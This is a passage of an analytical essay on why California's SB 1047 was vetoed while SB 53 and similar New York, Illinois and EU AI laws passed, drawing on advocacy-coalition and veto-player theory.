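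Pelosi and the eight representatives had no vote in Sacramento, but they were senior officeholders with direct access to the governor. Before the August 30 cutoff, they objected in writing to a bill that most Democratic state legislators wanted. Musk and the three big opponents had also taken opposing positions by then, so the splits among Democrats and within the industry are both on the record.

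A divided industry should have helped SB 1047 and a divided party should have hurt it, so the veto as a whole isn't evidence that elite divisions decide whether AI safety laws pass. The effect of each division can still be tested separately.

### What is known about access to Newsom

Many supporters believe that wealthy donors persuaded Newsom to veto the bill, and they often name Ron Conway, an early investor in technology companies; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; and Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator. The evidence for this varies greatly in strength.

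| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Eight House Democrats asked Newsom for a veto | Documented in their letter of August 15, 2024 |
| Pelosi opposed the bill | Documented in public statements before and after the veto |
| Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist | Reported by Transformer |
| Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 | Reported by Astral Codex Ten |
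| Conway lobbied against SB 1047 | Reported by both, without a named witness or a document |
| Newsom owed similar favors to Hoffman and Tan | Astral Codex Ten's guess |

Lobbying and campaign finance records can settle the claims about Kinney and the $200,000. Even if both are true, they show only that opponents could reach the governor. Nobody has produced a record of what Conway or Kinney told Newsom, or of how he reacted. Astral Codex Ten also repeats a claim by anonymous insiders that Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener because he might run against her daughter to succeed her in the House. If that is true, the quarrel among Democrats was partly about something other than AI.

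The bill's opponents had a simpler explanation for the veto. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted it and said that Newsom regarded the tech industry as a crown jewel of California's economy. If so, Newsom had reason to veto a bill the industry hated even without donors explaining its risks to him.

### Newsom's stated reason

Newsom objected that the bill ignored small models, did not consider how people used a model, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

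The bill did exempt small models, so a specialized biology model that cost $5 million to train would not have been covered, however dangerous it was. The complaint about uses is partly right. The duties depended on a model's size and cost, so a company whose large model only answered customer service questions would have had to meet them. But they applied to the model as a whole, and no function needed its own approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and reprints the message in full on the blog thezvi, adds that regulating uses can't work for a general model because once people can download it, they will use it for whatever it can do.

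Narrow coverage is a less believable reason for the veto. Opponents had spent months warning that SB 1047 would hurt small developers, and Newsom had worried aloud about a "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought there were reasonable arguments against the bill but didn't consider its narrow coverage one of them. If Newsom wanted wider coverage, he could have signed the bill and asked the legislature to extend it. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models but has no general liability for harm.

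But critics of the message often leave out that Newsom also warned, in the same passage, that the bill might hold back innovation, and further on asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Ball accepted that Newsom did intend to regulate AI later. Most plausibly, Newsom thought the bill burdened the industry too much for an uncertain benefit, and put forward the argument about small models because it sounded better coming from someone about to block a safety law. That would still be an objection to the bill's design, though not the one he emphasized.

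### Did the industry split help the bill pass?

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1, three months before Anthropic and Musk came out in support of it. Their support therefore can't explain that vote, which rules out the industry split as a cause at this stage.

The industry's split is consistent with the result of the August votes, but the margins were comfortable. The bill needed 41 votes in the Assembly and got 48, so defeating it would have required eight supporters to withhold their votes. In the Senate, it would have required ten of the 30 supporters to do the same. There is no evidence that so many legislators were waiting to hear from Anthropic or Musk. The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine between May and August, as industry opposition became less united. The companies' lobbying over the summer is a likely reason, and the bill might have lost more votes without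 the split.

The split more plausibly had an indirect effect on the bill's passage. Anthropic named changes that would satisfy it, which gave Wiener someone in the industry to bargain with. If every large developer had demanded the bill's defeat, it might have reached the floor with its perjury penalties and new agency intact. Some moderate Democrats might then have withdrawn their support, though it is uncertain whether eight of them would have. The split clearly affected the bill's contents and probably made legislators more comfortable voting for it, but the legislature seems likely to have passed some version without the split.

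### Did the party split cause the veto?

Lofgren and the other representatives wrote to Newsom six weeks before the veto, so their letter could have influenced his decision. They also had access to him. Roll Call published a photograph of Lofgren and Newsom sitting together at the Democratic National Convention a few days after the letter. Newsom's reasons for the veto partly match theirs, since both preferred rules about demonstrated harms to rules about hypothetical ones.

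The match between the veto message and the argument made by members of Congress is weak evidence that they influenced Newsom, because he could have heard the same argument from Li, Google or several trade associations. It would be almost as likely to appear in the message if no member of Congress had made it. No direct evidence has come to light, such as a note from an adviser saying that Newsom could sign the bill if Pelosi dropped her opposition.

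The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark Newsom made to the Los Angeles Times in September, quoted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He called SB 1047 one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". Taken literally, this means that Newsom was undecided and a well-placed person could have changed the outcome in either direction. It may also have been a polite way to avoid committing to either side. The remark also doesn't identify the last caller. A Democratic colleague would support the party-split explanation, while an investor or a chief executive would support the industry-lobbying explanation.

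The contrast between the legislature and the governor fits Hart's point about obscure decisions. Legislators voted in public on a bill that had national press coverage and, according to polls, the support of most Californians, while Newsom decided in private. The tech industry had another success that session at an even less visible stage, and it did not need a split among Democrats in Congress. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies for harming children passed every vote unanimously until the Senate Appropriations Committee raised the legal threshold and lowered the fines, closely following Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal then withdrew the bill.

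### Would Newsom have vetoed it anyway?

If Pelosi, Lofgren and the seven other members of Congress who opposed the bill had stayed silent, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investors would still have opposed it, Li would still have written the article, and Newsom would still have worried about the state's most valuable industry. Other Democratic governors acted on similar worries that year. Ned Lamont of Connecticut stopped a broad AI bill by threatening a veto, and Jared Polis of Colorado signed one reluctantly. Those bills dealt mainly with discrimination and other everyday harms, so the comparison is imperfect, but they suggest that a governor friendly to technology may dislike an AI law even if no members of Congress speak out against it.

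Newsom was willing to regulate AI. By Roll Call's count, he signed 17 AI bills in the same session, on matters such as deepfakes and data transparency. The Democratic letter also gave him cover within the party, which a company could not. In Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, Pelosi thanks Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big tech, to dominate AI. Such support made it easier to present a decision that Google and OpenAI had wanted as a defense of smaller players, which could have mattered to a governor with national ambitions.

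The split among Democrats probably didn't decide the outcome, since a veto still looks more likely than not without it. Without the industry's opposition, Newsom would have been much more likely to sign the bill, because most of the pressure on him and much of the economic worry came from the industry. But this reflects how strong the opposition was, rather than any effect of division within the industry. If Anthropic and Musk had joined the opposition, Newsom would have had even more reason to veto the bill.

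## How rival coalitions bargained over SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener, and New York and Illinois enacted similar laws within the next ten months. Most of the big companies that had fought SB 1047 accepted these laws or at least stopped opposing them in public. If the laws passed because of this change, that supports the claim that elites decide whether AI safety laws pass. But the companies may have changed their position only because the new laws required less of them than SB 1047 would have.

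### The advocacy coalition framework

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. An advocacy coalition is a group of people from different organizations who share policy beliefs and coordinate over years. Legislators, officials, companies, scientists and journalists can all belong to the same coalition. Rival coalitions compete to turn their beliefs into law.

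*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs, such as the view that the state should force AI developers to guard against catastrophes, apply to one subject. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether a developer should have three days or fifteen to report an accident. People give up secondary beliefs first, so they usually compromise on details and tend to keep the same allies and opponents for about ten years.

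Coalitions can also undergo policy-oriented learning, a lasting change in beliefs or intentions that comes from experience. It is most likely to spread between coalitions when conflict is moderate and professionals from both sides meet in a forum too prestigious to ignore. A policy broker is someone who mainly wants to limit the conflict and find a reasonable solution. New evidence can change policy by persuading a broker, even if neither coalition changes its mind.

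The framework has four main paths to a major policy change:

- an outside shock, such as a change of government or a recession;
- an internal shock, such as a disaster or scandal in the policy area itself;
- learning;
- a negotiated agreement, which is most likely when both coalitions find the status quo unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their fight.

At least one of these paths is supposed to be necessary for policy change, but none guarantees it. According to Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of notes on a review of 67 studies, researchers found outside events in 78 of 131 policy changes, learning in 73, negotiation in 41 and internal events in 13. More than half of the changes involved several paths, and eight involved none that the researchers could identify. The studies covered only 17 cases in which policy stayed the same, so they provide little evidence of how often a shock or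 a negotiation fails to change policy.

Critics object that the framework predicts slow change and doesn't explain why people who agree with each other coordinate. *Policy making and collective action* (Schlager 1995) illustrates the second problem with a study of American offshore oil leasing. The study's researchers grouped oil companies into one coalition and environmental groups into another because each coalition's members expressed similar beliefs, but didn't show that the members acted together. Federal agencies changed their positions around the time of the oil crises and President Carter's election, and the researchers' explanation didn't include anything the coalitions did.

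Weible and Nohrstedt reply that shared beliefs make cooperation easier and that coordination can consist of just exchanging information. People also exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, which makes not getting involved seem dangerous. The ten years are mainly advice on how long to study a policy, and a shock or a deal can change the policy sooner.

This reply explains campaigners better than it explains companies with money at stake. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, therefore add "material beliefs", which are beliefs about short-term benefits to oneself or one's group. They studied the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of munitions dumped in German waters after the Second World War. Financial and political interests at first helped preserve a policy of removing munitions only when they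 posed an immediate danger. Systematic clearance won support once those interests began to align with environmental goals. The AI companies' behavior in 2025 looks more like this shift in interests than a change of conviction.

### The working group as a broker

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, favored public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls it ironic that these recommendations mostly resembled what Newsom had just vetoed.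 The big exception was legal liability, which the group did not seriously discuss.

It is unclear whether anyone learned much from the group, although it was prestigious and academic, much like the forums in which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected learning. Both sides used the report to support what they already wanted. Anthropic cited the report's principle of "trust but verify", while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its warning against thresholds based on a company's size. The report probably helped Newsom most, because he could now sign a bill based on his own experts' advice without appearing to reverse himself.

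The working group's experts did not get everything they recommended. They pointed out that a small company can build a risky model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. They also emphasized independent evaluation, but the final bill does not require audits. *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025) attributes both outcomes to lobbying by large companies and venture capital firms. The working group made a deal easier, but the companies had enough bargaining power to decide some of its most important terms.

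### What Wiener gave up

SB 53 left out most of what companies had strongly opposed in SB 1047. It had no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It did not require companies renting out computing power to check what their customers were training, and it dropped the proposed Board of Frontier Models. Wiener kept the whistleblower protections, the computing threshold, the public computing cluster and the requirement that developers follow a safety plan.

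Legislators then weakened SB 53 itself, mostly in late August and early September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) gives the purpose as addressing "opposition concerns" and lists the changes:

- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
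- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers.
- Some incidents now count only if they cause harm. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights, for instance, unless it leads to death or injury.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which leaves outside testers and auditors exposed.
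- Risk assessments of models used inside a company go to the state confidentially instead of to the public.

These concessions seem to fit the framework's prediction that people give up details before core beliefs. Supporters kept the principle that the state can bind frontier developers but traded away the means of enforcing it. However, liability was central to SB 1047, and calling it a secondary belief because Wiener dropped it makes the prediction impossible to refute. A fair test would have required asking supporters in 2024 what they would never give up.

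### How the companies moved

SB 1047 had 165 registered opponents, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, while SB 53 had nine. Four of the nine, including the California Chamber of Commerce, would have dropped their opposition in return for further amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta registered no position. Supporters included Anthropic, the state's main labor federation, the University of California and dozens of AI safety and children's groups.

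Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after legislators had removed the audits. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The endorsement was much warmer than its letter about SB 1047, but Anthropic also had less to lose by supporting SB 53, since by its own account it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. A law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Anthropic still wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, but it did not ask for audits or liability.

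OpenAI moved from opposition to bargaining. In an August 11 letter, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict. This gave OpenAI part of what it wanted, though no document shows that the letter was the reason. After Newsom signed, OpenAI and Meta offered what the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* calls "soft support". Meta had started a political fund in August to fight AI regulation in California, so its support may have been little more than politeness. Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, arguing that state AI laws could unconstitutionally burden interstate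 commerce.

Under the thirty-day coding rule, the cutoff for SB 53 is August 30, 2025. OpenAI's letter qualifies, but Anthropic's endorsement came nine days too late. Unless an earlier document shows that a big developer backed the bill as it stood, SB 53 counts as having become law without a recorded split in the industry. The endorsement looks more like a result of the September bargain than a cause of it. In early September, before Anthropic announced its support, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 within the month at about 75%.

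### SB 1047 and SB 53 as a matched pair

Too much changed in the year between the two bills to treat them as a natural experiment, even though they had the same author, the same governor and much the same subject.

| What changed | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Separable from elite agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Liability for harm, audits, shutdown ability | Disclosure, incident reports, small fines | No |
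| Industry positions | 165 registered opponents | Nine, some of them conditional | No, this is the agreement |
| Expert advice | Leading researchers on opposite sides | Report from Newsom's own working group | Partly |
| Federal politics | Biden's executive order in force | Order revoked; Congress had considered barring state AI laws | Yes |
| Rules abroad | EU duties for AI models not yet in effect | EU duties in effect; most leading developers had signed the code | Yes |
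| Technology | Less capable models | Developers reporting jumps in dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| Newsom's ambitions | Possible run for president in 2028 | The same run, a year closer | In principle |

The content of SB 53 can't be separated from industry's positions on it, because legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition, and opposition fell because the bill was narrower. The expert group's report is easier to separate, since the group finished it two months before the main concessions. But Newsom chose the group's leaders, including a prominent opponent of SB 1047, so its advice was not entirely independent of the people who had to agree to the bill.

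Federal and EU policy changed independently of any deal in California. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he could point to federal work on AI safety, but by 2025 Trump had revoked the order behind much of it. The revocation made state action easier to justify, especially for a Democrat. The EU rules reduced the extra cost of complying with SB 53, because companies that had signed the EU's code of practice already had to write safety frameworks, though not to publish them in full. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited developers' own reports of more dangerous capabilities in arguing for the bill, but there is no sign that these reports changed Newsom's mind.

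Newsom's ambitions could have pushed him either way. Transformer mentions polls in which most California Democrats didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and says Newsom's wife publicly supported regulation. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought Newsom needed the tech industry's money. All these pressures probably existed in 2024 too, and if they hardly changed, they can't explain much of why he vetoed that year's bill but signed SB 53.

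If Wiener had sent Newsom SB 1047 again in 2025, word for word, the same companies would have fought it, and Newsom would probably have vetoed it despite the changes in Washington. If Wiener had written SB 53 in 2024, Newsom, who signed other AI bills that year, might well have signed it. If both guesses are right, the bill's content was decisive, and agreement among elites was mostly how it had its effect. That would count against the claim that divisions among elites matter more than a bill's content.

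### New York: a governor rewrites the bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, by votes of 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The bill used nearly the same thresholds for computing and training cost as SB 1047. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Kathy Hochul, the state's Democratic governor, was the most powerful critic of this version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul proposed replacing it with a text almost identical to SB 53. The bill's sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, were also Democrats. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down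 AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate in which Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators couldn't accept it. Legislative leaders eventually won some additions.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislators promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced the cost threshold with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, a power no California agency has under SB 53.

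OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that they liked having similar laws in two large state economies. A company that already has to obey SB 53 saves money if New York copies it, so Newsom's signature made agreement in New York easier.

The dispute between Hochul and the legislature divided members of one party whose consent the bill needed, so it should have hurt the bill's chances. The bill became law anyway, in a weaker form. If Hochul's objections were on record by the November 19 cutoff, New York counts against the claim that such divisions decide whether a measure passes. The bill survived partly because chapter amendments let Hochul change the law without vetoing it. California has no equally settled practice, and in 2024 Newsom had to accept SB 1047 as written or reject it.

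### Illinois: the audits return

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with no votes against it in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups criticized it over liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

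The act requires the yearly outside audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 less than a year before. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check only whether a company follows its own standards, so a developer with a vague or undemanding plan could pass easily.

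OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with the trade groups, a split that should have helped the bill. The bill passed, but the House vote was unanimous, so there is little reason to think legislators needed the two companies' support. That support more plausibly protected the audit requirement, since trade groups would have struggled to call it unworkable while two of the leading developers accepted it.

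### Did weaker duties buy agreement?

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | None | Yes, with quarterly reports to directors |
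| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California and New York, the large developers mostly became friendlier to legislation as its requirements shrank. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, California's SB 1047 would have set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. New York's legislature chose the same amounts, and Hochul cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

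Illinois doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported a law with stricter duties than California's or New York's. One possible reason is that a company that has already written a safety plan for California pays relatively little to have someone check it. Lawmakers also estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). California's weaker law may therefore have made the Illinois law easier to pass.

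The weaker laws also have practical effects. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon its safety plan without breaking any law, but now it risks a fine. Transformer suggests that courts may use the published plans to decide what counts as reasonable care after an AI system has caused harm. If so, some of the liability Wiener gave up could return through ordinary lawsuits.

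## How veto rights shaped the EU fight over foundation models

Nobody in the EU can stop an AI bill alone, as Governors Gavin Newsom and Kathy Hochul each could, but in November 2023 three governments came close to having that power. France, Germany and Italy, with nearly half of the EU's population, turned against binding rules for foundation models near the end of the AI Act talks. The rules became law anyway, which counts against the idea that a law usually fails when the people who must consent to it are split.

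### Tsebelis's veto-player theory

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change existing law, such as a president with a veto, a chamber of a legislature, or a party that a coalition government needs to keep its majority. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around this idea to compare countries with very different constitutions. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) predicted that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move apart, because there is less likely to be a new law that every player prefers to the old one.

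Suppose three parties govern together and must agree on how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Existing law stands at 20. Each party accepts any new law closer to its own position than existing law.

| Party | Wants | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 to 60 |
| B | 50 | 20 to 80 |
| C | 80 | Anything above 20 |

The laws that all three accept lie between 20 and 60. If A's position moved down to 25, A would accept nothing above 30, so the parties could pass only a slightly stricter law, between 20 and 30. If A moved to 10, it would accept only laws between 0 and 20, which B and C both reject, so existing law would stay in place. A government can therefore dilute a new law if it wants rules only slightly stricter than existing law, and it will block the new law if it wants weaker rules than those already in place.

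Adding a fourth party at 60 would change nothing, because it accepts everything that A, B and C can agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. Simply counting vetoes can therefore make a political system look more deadlocked than it is.

The outcome also depends on who makes the final offer. If C can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it will choose a law just below 60, which A barely prefers to existing law. If A makes the proposal, the result is 40.

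When a collective body votes by simple majority, division among its members makes more changes possible because many different majorities can form. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that division makes change harder when a body needs a qualified majority, a share of votes well above half. There may then be no proposal that enough members prefer to existing law. The Council, where the EU's governments vote, needs a qualified majority. Until the 1980s it usually decided by unanimity, which made every government a veto player. Tsebelis credits the 1987 switch to qualified majorities with making possible the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within five years.

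### Why three large countries needed a fourth

According to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*, a law passes in the Council if at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of 27, vote in favor and those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments representing more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them, because the population condition does not apply when fewer than four vote against (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*).

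In 2023 Germany had about 84 million people, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, out of roughly 448 million in the EU:

(84 + 68 + 59) / 448 ≈ 47%.

If only France, Germany and Italy had voted no, the law would have passed by 24 votes to 3, even though the other 24 countries had only 53% of the EU's population, less than the 65% normally required. Any fourth country, even Malta with about half a million people, could have joined them to block the law by voting no or abstaining, because an abstention counts as a vote against.

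France, Germany and Italy could delay a vote without a fourth country. Under the Ioannina compromise, according to CVCE, a research center on European integration, the Council must keep looking for a solution if opponents represent at least 55% of the population needed to block. Blocking requires 35% of the EU's population, so the threshold for delay is about 19%. The three countries had more than twice that share, but the rule only lets opponents delay a vote.

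### From the walkout to the final vote

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use and had no chapter on foundation models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament responded by adding such a chapter. Under Parliament's position of June 2023, developers of all foundation models would have had to test them, reduce foreseeable risks, document them and register them in an EU database.

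Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the member governments. It proposed tiers, with basic duties for most models and stricter rules for "high-impact" ones. By late October Parliament's negotiators seemed willing to accept this. But Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the tiers.

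The opposition came into the open on November 9, when officials in a Council working group objected to any regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) attributes the walkout to Spain's lack of a clear mandate. A few days later, when the talks had restarted, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that on the day of the walkout he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

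Italy, France and Germany then set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself, and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, with details such as its size, intended use, limitations and safety test results. A governance body could check the cards, but governments would consider penalties only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the codes and failed to correct this. The three governments also rejected the tiers.

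Newsom made a similar argument about regulating uses when he vetoed SB 1047 ten months later. The argument is reasonable for software with one purpose, but for a general model it leaves most of the work to companies that did not train the model and may not be able to inspect it.

Rinke, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, reported that the paper was expected to speed up the talks, but at first it slowed them. A Parliament official called it a declaration of war, according to Euractiv (2023), and Parliament's negotiators canceled a meeting on November 20. Table.Media concluded that binding rules for foundation models would foreseeably fail to get a qualified majority. That was correct only if at least one more government joined Germany, France and Italy or abstained. Another meeting on November 27 ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence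 Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The last round of talks began on December 6. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) explains that the negotiators wanted to finish before Parliament dissolved for the 2024 elections. They settled the main points on foundation models in the first session, which ran through the night. By the end of it, the hardest dispute was about police use of AI, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The negotiators announced a deal on the whole Act late on December 8.

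The governments still had to approve the text. In January 2024 France, Germany and Austria hinted that they might vote no, Austria mainly because of data protection. Together they had about 36% of the EU's population, just enough to meet the population condition for a blocking minority, but they needed a fourth government, such as Italy's. Germany and Italy instead decided to accept the text, so France could not block it. On February 2, the member states' ambassadors approved the Act unanimously. Parliament passed it in March, and the Council formally adopted it in May.

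### Divisions within governments and industry

In Germany, Economy Minister Robert Habeck, a Green, and Digital Minister Volker Wissing, of the pro-business Free Democrats, shared responsibility for the negotiations, according to DailyAI. Both ministries supported the joint paper. Wissing told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology". The ministers later disagreed over whether to accept the December deal. Wissing held out until the end of January, while Habeck's ministry was more willing to agree.

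When German coalition partners can't agree on an EU law, Germany usually abstains, and an abstention counts as a no. Wissing's party could therefore have had Germany's population of 84 million counted against the law without persuading the rest of the government.

The French government was more united in public. President Emmanuel Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the Paris start-up Mistral (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). But Thierry Breton, a former French minister who was then the EU commissioner in charge of the Act, said that Mistral was defending its own interests, not the general interest.

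Critics of the French position focused on Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022. O advised Mistral from its founding and owned shares in it. In 2023 he warned that the AI Act could kill the company, and he also sat on the French government's expert committee on generative AI. He denied having a conflict of interest. O clearly had access to the people deciding France's position, which was close to Mistral's, but no published record shows what he told Macron or whether it changed anything. Macron had wanted French technology companies to succeed long before Mistral existed, and Germany adopted the same position without O. He probably made the case more persuasive to a government that was already inclined to accept it.

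Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, which had just announced an investment of about $500 million from a group that included Bosch and SAP. Aleph Alpha and Mistral argued that rules designed for large American companies would burden smaller European competitors most. The American companies also lobbied for lighter duties, although they could afford compliance departments. In February 2024, a few weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Several members of Parliament complained that France had fought for European independence on behalf of a company that was negotiating with an American one.

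Companies that build products on other companies' models had the opposite interest. A small firm that turns a foundation model into a hiring tool must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which means it needs to know how the model works and where it fails. If the model's developer has no duties, the small firm carries the legal risk without that information. The European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, therefore asked for binding duties on foundation model developers.

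Most European businesses did not oppose AI regulation in general. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith 2023) analyzed 505 responses to a 2020 Commission consultation. Respondents rated the importance of several mandatory requirements from 1 to 5, and a statistical model predicted average ratings of 4.2 for businesses and 4.7 for nongovernmental organizations. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses. Businesses in countries with strong AI industries wanted somewhat less, at 4.1, than those in countries with weak ones, at 4.4. This fits the later behavior of France and Germany, but the difference is small, and the responses came two years before ChatGPT. A business that supported human oversight of a hiring tool in 2020 could still have opposed rules for foundation models in 2023.

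### What the holdouts gained

| Subject | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | None | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, heavier ones for those with systemic risk |
| Information | A model card | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Safety | Testing results on the model card | For models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
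| Codes | The main form of regulation | A voluntary way to show compliance |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments lost on tiers and penalties, which they had explicitly rejected. Their clearest gain was the code of practice, which let companies help write the detailed rules. They also got a delay before fines, because the duties for models started in August 2025 but the Commission couldn't impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption was useful to Mistral, which had made its first models free to download.

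Who won on the computing threshold for systemic risk is less clear. Chun and colleagues report that 10^25 operations was a compromise between the 10^24 and 10^26 that Parliament and the Commission had demanded. By that account, the number did not come from the joint paper. The choice mattered because in December 2023 a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no existing model, while 10^25 covered only a few, such as GPT-4.

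In March 2024, Clark (2024) guessed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that Mistral Large, a new model from a European start-up, had probably already crossed the threshold. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Experts and some governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can make the change without a new law, so the governments could still win part of what they wanted in 2023 by persuading it.

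Much of the dilution also came before the revolt. Parliament had wanted every developer to assess and reduce risks, but the final Act requires this only for the most powerful models. Spain had proposed that distinction in October, and the three governments opposed it. The final text is much closer to the Spanish plan than to the joint paper. The revolt probably gave the codes a larger role and made the exemptions more generous, but the basic structure would have been similar without it.

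### Why the division did not stop the rules

The joint paper was public more than two months before the ambassadors voted, so the split among governments easily meets the thirty-day rule for evidence. That split should have hurt the Act because it divided people whose consent the Act needed, while the split within industry should have helped. The outcome as a whole therefore can't count for or against the claim that elite divisions decide whether AI safety laws pass. But the split among governments did not stop the rules, and there are several plausible reasons why.

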